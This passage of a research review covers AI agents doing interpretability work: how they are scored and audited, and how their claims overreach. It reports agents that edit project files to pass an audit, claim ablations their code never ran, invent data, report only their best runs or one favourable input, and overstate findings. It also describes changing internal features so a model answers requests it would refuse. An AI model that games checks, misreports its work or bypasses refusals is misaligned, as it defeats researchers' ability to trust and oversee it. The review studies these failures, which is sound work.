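The agent would have gathered more evidence in other rounds. But it wrote in its final summary that the head works "with high accuracy across diverse prompts", without giving the number of prompts it tested or describing how they differed.

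The new prompts did improve the explanation in one respect. The agent reported that the head responds to people's names but not to companies or celestial bodies. It couldn't have found this limit in the IOI prompts, which mention only people. The limit may not hold in other kinds of sentence, because Merullo and colleagues found that similar heads in GPT-2 medium also copy colours.

#### Why the extra work didn't raise the score

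Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot baseline, in which Claude Opus 4.1 received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. The results came from ten of the task prompts and ten randomly chosen prompts for patching. The baseline couldn't write new prompts or follow up on surprising results, but it scored about as well as the agent.

The scoring method helps explain this. Another language model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper, and the system earned credit if the match was right. Suppose the paper describes a head as copying the recipient's name. The baseline can earn full credit by giving that description after seeing ten IOI sentences. An agent that also tests other verbs and correctly reports that the head works with "talked to" can't earn more.

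An agent could even lose credit for discovering a broader role. An agent that described head 10.7's general role in copy suppression, for example, would get credit only if GPT-5 matched this to the published description of a Negative Name Mover.

Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation has no direct way to reward tests of generalization. They propose a second measure that doesn't rely on the original researchers' published explanations. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, assuming that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. But they calculate this on 40 examples of the same task, so an agent would still gain nothing by finding out what the heads do outside that task.

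#### Recalling the IOI circuit from memory

An agent may also recall the right answer instead of finding it through experiments. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any results or web access. It correctly listed all three Name Movers, all four S-Inhibition Heads, all four Induction Heads and both Previous Token Heads. It also named the three Duplicate Token Heads, but added two heads that don't belong in that class. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also recalled parts of the circuit but made more mistakes.

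This would have been easy to miss because Claude never said during its analysis that it recognized the task. Most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and they didn't exactly match the published findings.

A model may be able to guess the explanation of a circuit even if it doesn't remember the circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about entity tracking, it said it didn't know the published circuit. From one example prompt, it still produced a general account close to the published one, in which some heads link objects to boxes and later heads retrieve the right object.

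To see how much the experiments mattered for IOI, Haklay and colleagues added noise to the results that the tools returned:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The model receives the real result at α = 0 and only a shuffled one at α = 1. The accuracy of both the agent and the baseline changed little up to about α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. Memory alone can't explain this drop, because a model that ignored the experiments would have done equally well at every noise level.

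The small change at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. In an invented example, a head's output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.6, the real result contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to "Mary", while shuffling might put 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on an unrelated word. The false signal is stronger, but it falls on a different word for each prompt, while the real signal always falls on the recipient's name. The noise test can't show whether Claude notices this pattern by comparing prompts or picks out the name because it remembers what the head is supposed to do, and either might happen.

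### Why an agent might not test a finding's scope

Tests on new prompts take extra work, and they earn no credit when an agent is scored only on whether its answer matches a published one. Neither team trained its agent on these scores, so the agents can't have learned from them to skip such tests. But the scores may influence the people who build agents. A developer who compares Haklay and colleagues' two systems by score alone has little reason to choose the one that makes 14 tool calls per component when the single-pass system does about as well.

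Memorized findings could have a similar effect. If an agent already associates head 9.9 with moving names, results from 20 ordinary IOI prompts will seem to confirm this, and further tests may seem unnecessary. But the published label comes from the same kind of prompt, so the agreement adds almost no evidence about what the head does on other wordings.

This second explanation is plausible but untested. Claude Opus 4.1 could recall the IOI circuit and still wrote new prompts for it, presumably because its instructions required them. A direct test would leave out that instruction and compare how many new prompts an agent writes for circuits it can and can't recall.

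Such tests also involve a trade-off. Khan and colleagues used semi-synthetic circuits to reduce the risk that the agent would recall a known explanation, but the inputs to those circuits have no natural wording to vary. Haklay and colleagues used circuits from language models, where wording matters, but only a few such circuits have detailed explanations, and the agent may already know them. Khan and colleagues' Llama-3-8B case comes closest to avoiding both problems because its source paper appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the models they tested, but it covers only one arithmetic format.

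### Questions answered from attribution graphs

An agent that reads an attribution graph starts with even less evidence about how widely a circuit applies, because each graph describes one prompt. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presents a multi-agent system that follows the links in a graph to answer plain-language questions such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?"

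They tested it on three tasks:

- detecting irrelevant features that influence a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations
- extracting hidden knowledge from models fine-tuned to keep a word secret, as in the game Taboo
- getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, by changing features inside it

On all three tasks, the system matched or outperformed task-specific methods that didn't use the attribution graph. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents reading attribution graphs are a practical way to automate interpretability.

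These tasks give different amounts of evidence about whether an explanation holds beyond one prompt. The researchers know the secret word, which is a fact about the whole model, so they can check the answer whichever prompt produced the graph. For a refused request, they can see whether changing a feature works on that request, but they would have to try other requests before claiming that the feature controls refusal. Likewise, a graph can show that an irrelevant feature influenced one of a probe's predictions, but not that the probe generally relies on it.

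The abstract of *Circuit Oracle* doesn't mention checking an answer on other prompts. This matters more if a user takes the answer as a description of the model in general than if they ask only about one prediction, as in the example question.

A system that reads graphs can include such checks, as Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting does. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a version of that work, notes that automatic feature labels often haven't been causally validated.

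### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Agents would need fewer new prompts if they could examine a model on one prompt and predict what it would do on others. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Would this change your answer?*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their explanations concern a model's behaviour rather than its circuits, but they judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what happens when the prompt changes.

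The CHIVE pipeline collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Another model judges how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code with a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The model claimed that the function returned numbers from 2 to 9 for a certain input, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake. This gave the agent evidence, which the first edit alone could not provide, that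 the problem extended beyond the names "max" and "min".

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. Renaming the parameters changed the frequency from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit was true. The false claims were also plausible, because the agent had picked each edit as promising enough to test.

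#### Agents with and without access to activations

A separate agent then had to predict whether each claim was true. In one condition it saw only the transcript, meaning the original prompt and response. In the others it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
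- A sparse autoencoder divides an activation into features, each with a short description.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent edit the prompt or change the activations, because it could then have approximated the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict.

Agents that used any of the tools predicted the effects of edits no better than agents that read only the transcript. This held for two target models and for agents from three families of language models. It also held after Karvonen and colleagues had another model work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

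The tools sometimes improved the agents' predictions. On the code example, the natural-language autoencoder indicated that the model was representing a number between "min" and "max", which helped the agent predict that the names had caused the error. But on other claims, the tools didn't reveal the relevant information or misled the agent.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. The agent had to infer the causal link from both being mentioned. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake on Llama-3-8B when it saw that a component's output resembled the answer and inferred that the component caused the answer.

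#### What the result means for circuit explanations

This is evidence against relying on activations from a single run to predict behaviour on changed prompts. It is much weaker evidence about circuit analysis, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded ablation and activation patching and didn't test attribution graphs. An agent that intervened on the original prompt might have made better predictions.

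Karvonen and colleagues point out further limits in their post about the study. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and the tools may work better on more complex behaviour. Researchers also use these tools to look for signs of what a model believed, which the study didn't test. Karvonen and colleagues still conclude that causal claims based on the tools' output should count only as suggestive evidence.

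The agent that runs CHIVE's investigations also routinely tests altered prompts, and a complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. In some cases, the agent tested prompts beyond the original conversation. For example, after a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB, the agent found the same behavior on other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

Researchers could score circuit explanations in a similar way. They could give a judge an agent's description of a head, ask the judge to predict what the head will do on prompts the agent never saw, and then run those prompts to check. An agent that described head 9.9 as reading the second name in a pair would lose credit on prompts where the names were swapped, so an agent that had tested both orders would have an advantage over a single-pass system.

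## Audits and working reports of agent-run research

In the controlled tests, agents received a circuit and had to explain it. An agent that runs a whole project also chooses the prompts, does the experiments and writes the report, so it decides how general its claims are. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 complete interpretability projects. In ten, an agent replicated published work, such as the IOI circuit or copy suppression. In another ten, an agent investigated an open question, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers.

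### What the audit checked

The auditor, MechEvalAgent, is itself an agent, which Bai and colleagues developed on Claude Code. It reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and marks each item on a checklist as a pass or a fail. The checklist covers three dimensions:

| Dimension | What MechEvalAgent asks |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the plan, code, results and conclusions agree with each other? |
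| Reproducibility | Does the code run, and does a fresh attempt without the original report reach the same results? |
| Generalizability | Does the finding hold on a new model and on new data, and does any new method work on a similar task? |

A project passes a generalizability item if MechEvalAgent finds one example that works, and the agent has up to three tries to find a suitable model or input. Bai and colleagues ran each audit three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed in all three.

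More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The generalizability failures were all in human-written repositories, with none in the 20 agent projects.

This result is only weak evidence that the agents' findings hold widely. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their choice of tasks, because the human repositories often contained demonstration code written for one model architecture, while the agents' tasks weren't tied to one. Some of the human failures may therefore have occurred because the code was hard to move to another model.

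The criterion is also lenient. Suppose that a finding holds on a fraction p of new prompts, and that MechEvalAgent picks its prompts at random. The probability that at least one of three prompts works is 1 − (1 − p)³, and this has to happen in all three audits:

probability of passing = (1 − (1 − p)³)³

A finding that holds on only half of new prompts would pass 67% of the time, and one that holds on 80% would pass 98% of the time. The real chances are probably higher, since an auditor looking for an example is likely to choose one that resembles the original data. When testing a finding on a new model, MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether the early layers had a similar function, which the human judges considered insufficient. It also tended to pass ambiguous cases, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

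### How far to trust the auditor

Human judges assessed the same projects with the same checklist. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. When Bai and colleagues removed its access to the code or stopped it from running the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average, so reading a report is much less reliable than rerunning the work.

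MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the judges found, and it reported 51 that they did not. The agent and the judges therefore agreed on 67 of the 138 failures that either reported, or 49%. The agreement rates are higher because they also count the many items that both passed.

The 51 extra failures could be false alarms or real problems that people missed. The judges rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests that most are real. But the judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge.

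Agreement was especially low, at 30% for the replications, on whether a new method carries over to another task. Chenhao Tan, one of MechEvalAgent's developers, says in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a study to generalize. Some look for the same result on other models, and others look for a method that works on other tasks.

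### Claims that went beyond the experiments

The generalizability items provide little information about the agents' projects, but some of the coherence and reproducibility failures are directly about scope. In one replication, the agent studied how a model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's scores and the model's. Its code had used only the first 20 examples, and its report didn't mention this, so a reader would have assumed that 0.66 was for the whole dataset. The agent hadn't selected favourable examples, since MechEvalAgent got a higher correlation, 0.72, on the full dataset.

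In a project on instructions in several languages, the agent reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as if it were an average over the full task, but the value came from the translation task alone. A human judge noticed the error and MechEvalAgent didn't.

Other conclusions contradicted the agent's own results. In the IOI replication, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorized the published finding. In a project on unanswerable questions, ablating the agent's circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Tan describes an agent whose "validation" of an IOI-style circuit checked only that each component was on a list of permitted ones. Tan also describes other agents that claimed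 to have run ablations when their code contained none.

All 20 agent projects also failed the item on statistical uncertainty, which requires error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests on the main results. Six of the ten human repositories passed it. Without such measures, readers may not notice that an average includes prompts where the effect is missing. Across the whole checklist, though, the agent projects passed about 75% of items, compared with 79% for the human ones.

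### Counting tests in agents' logs

The audit shows whether a finding held when somebody else tested it, not how often the original researcher had tested it. An agent that generalized from one prompt could pass if its guess was right. To find out how often agents check the scope of their findings, researchers would have to count the tests in the agents' logs that used prompts that played no part in the discovery. No published study appears to have done this for interpretability agents. Khan and colleagues came closest with their 31 Claude Code runs, but they counted causal tests, not tests on new prompts.

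The nearest equivalent from other fields is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, most of them in chemistry and materials science. One task is called circuit inference, but its circuits are networks of electrical resistors. A language model labelled each step in an agent's log as, for example, stating a hypothesis, running a test or updating a belief, and then recorded which steps depended on which.

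| Pattern | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never designs a test for it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief because a test refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 7% figure is the most relevant here, but it isn't a count of tests on new cases. Two different measurements of the same chemical sample could qualify, and the equivalent in circuit research would be ablating and then patching a head on the same prompt. The three models studied date from 2024 and 2025, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the logs.

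A raw count of tests could also be misleading. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that plans its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating how the results had changed its beliefs. It may have changed its mind without recording it, but a reader of the log couldn't tell which results supported which conclusion. A useful count for interpretability would therefore include both whether the agent tested its claim on new prompts and whether it narrowed the claim when those tests failed.

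### Goodfire's account of its own agents

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, had been using agents in its research for several months when it published *You and Your Research Agent* (2025). It wrote that a coding agent can run a set of tests and keep working until they pass, but a research agent has no equivalent check and must judge for itself whether an experiment is complete, whether the result is right, and whether to accept a null result or try something else.

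According to Goodfire, agents are biased towards optimism when they make these judgements. Some invented data when a bug prevented them from finishing. Some accepted an impossible accuracy of 100% as a breakthrough. Others presented weak results favorably, for instance by emphasizing the one input in a hundred that showed the effect.

Highlighting one input out of a hundred tried is worse than studying a single prompt chosen in advance. If an apparent effect turns up by chance on 1% of inputs, an agent that tries 100 independent inputs has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. A report that shows only that input gives the reader almost no evidence, even about similar prompts.

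Goodfire reports that these behaviours happened but not how often. It also describes agents doing well. One rediscovered a feature in a genomics model that Goodfire's researchers had already found, and agents often proposed good follow-up experiments after a first success. So an agent that stops too early may be able to think of further tests but not see a reason to run them.

Interpretability is also easier to check than the comparison with software suggests. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), a position paper, makes a similar contrast for agents that analyse biological data. Those agents can't rerun the experiment that produced their data, whereas an interpretability agent has access to the model and can run another prompt in seconds. Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents partly for this reason. No test can establish that a circuit explanation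 is finished, but an agent can easily check whether it still holds when the prompt is paraphrased.

### Reports on 2026 models

Goodfire expected many of these behaviours to disappear as models improved. The later evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from outside interpretability.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about models that make predictions from tables of data. They allowed six days and $3,000 in API credit for each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

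The agents still had trouble judging when to stop. Both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent, even though their own reviews had never recommended accepting the papers. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no significant misrepresentation of results. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative findings. They also tested beyond their original setting. For example, the agent working on personas found the same negative result on Qwen models of several sizes and on Llama-3.

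The other agent overgeneralized a negative finding. It tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In its own final review, the agent had already noted that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish a general negative, but it didn't fix the problem. These are only two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

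#### Rules that the agent's own data contradict

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, describes agents that made a general claim despite having evidence against it. Their task was to distinguish muons from electrons by when the particles' light reached a detector. One candidate measure was the spread of arrival times, which was wider for muons at 20 and 25 metres but about the same for both particles at 10 metres.

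In 7 of 28 runs, the agent gave an incorrect explanation to defend a result that looked right. In four of these, it stated a general rule that failed at a distance it had already tested. For example, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that electrons always give the wider spread, although its own table showed the reverse at 20 and 25 metres. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same kind of mistake in one run.

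These agents had enough data. Their instructions had told them to simulate all three distances, but they didn't compare their rule with the results. An interpretability agent could similarly test a circuit on ten paraphrases and still describe it in a way that the results on three of them contradict. Eulig classified the runs alone and after the fact, and presents them as proof that the failure occurs, not as an estimate of how often.

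#### Selective and misplaced numbers

Selective reporting also seems to have continued. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and removing the selection eliminated most of the claimed improvement. This resembles Goodfire's example of the one input in a hundred.

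Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined 135 papers that nine agents had written on 15 open problems in science. A language-model judge had passed 21 of them for integrity, although in a sample of 30, a different judge passed twice as many as the first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from another experiment, metric or run. A comparable error for a circuit would be to report its faithfulness score on the original template as its score on paraphrases, and searching the files for the number wouldn't reveal the mistake.

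*Beyond the Text* (2026) found inconsistencies between claims and code in 28 of 96 agent-written repositories. In eight cases the reported numbers could be reproduced even though the code didn't do what the agent claimed.

### Which explanations have measurements behind them

Researchers have proposed several reasons why agents might not test how widely a finding holds. There is some evidence that most of these causes exist, but no one has measured whether any of them is related to the number of new prompts an agent tries.

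| Proposed cause | What researchers have measured | What rests on testimony or inference |
|---|---|---|
| No rule for when a study is finished | Two agents stopped with most of their API credit unspent | That a clearer rule would lead to more tests of scope |
| Optimism | Individual reports that contradict their own results | How common it is, and whether it makes agents stop early |
| Failure to use evidence | Agents ignored evidence in 68% of logs from other fields | That interpretability agents do the same |
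| Scores that give no credit for extra tests | An agent that ran more tests scored no better | That the scores change how agents work |
| Memorized answers | An agent could recall the IOI circuit | That recall leads to fewer tests |

The lack of a stopping rule is the hardest of these to assess, because agents can also run too long. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe features in Gemma-2 2B. In one run, it reworded its description 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%, without investigating the feature further. In several others, it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. The agent had an explicit target and spent its extra effort on wording, so a stopping rule based on a score wouldn't necessarily lead to more tests on new inputs.

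Some evidence suggests that instructions help agents avoid wrong explanations. In Eulig's study, three of five Opus 4.6 runs with open-ended instructions ended in a wrong explanation, compared with none of five when the agent had to follow set steps that included challenging its own conclusions. Those instructions also fixed the distances to test, so it's unclear which change made the difference. Both Gemini runs with the same instructions still went wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues, however, found that the software directing an agent accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the underlying model's reasoning ability. But they compared two general-purpose designs, neither of which required the agent to test its conclusions on new cases.
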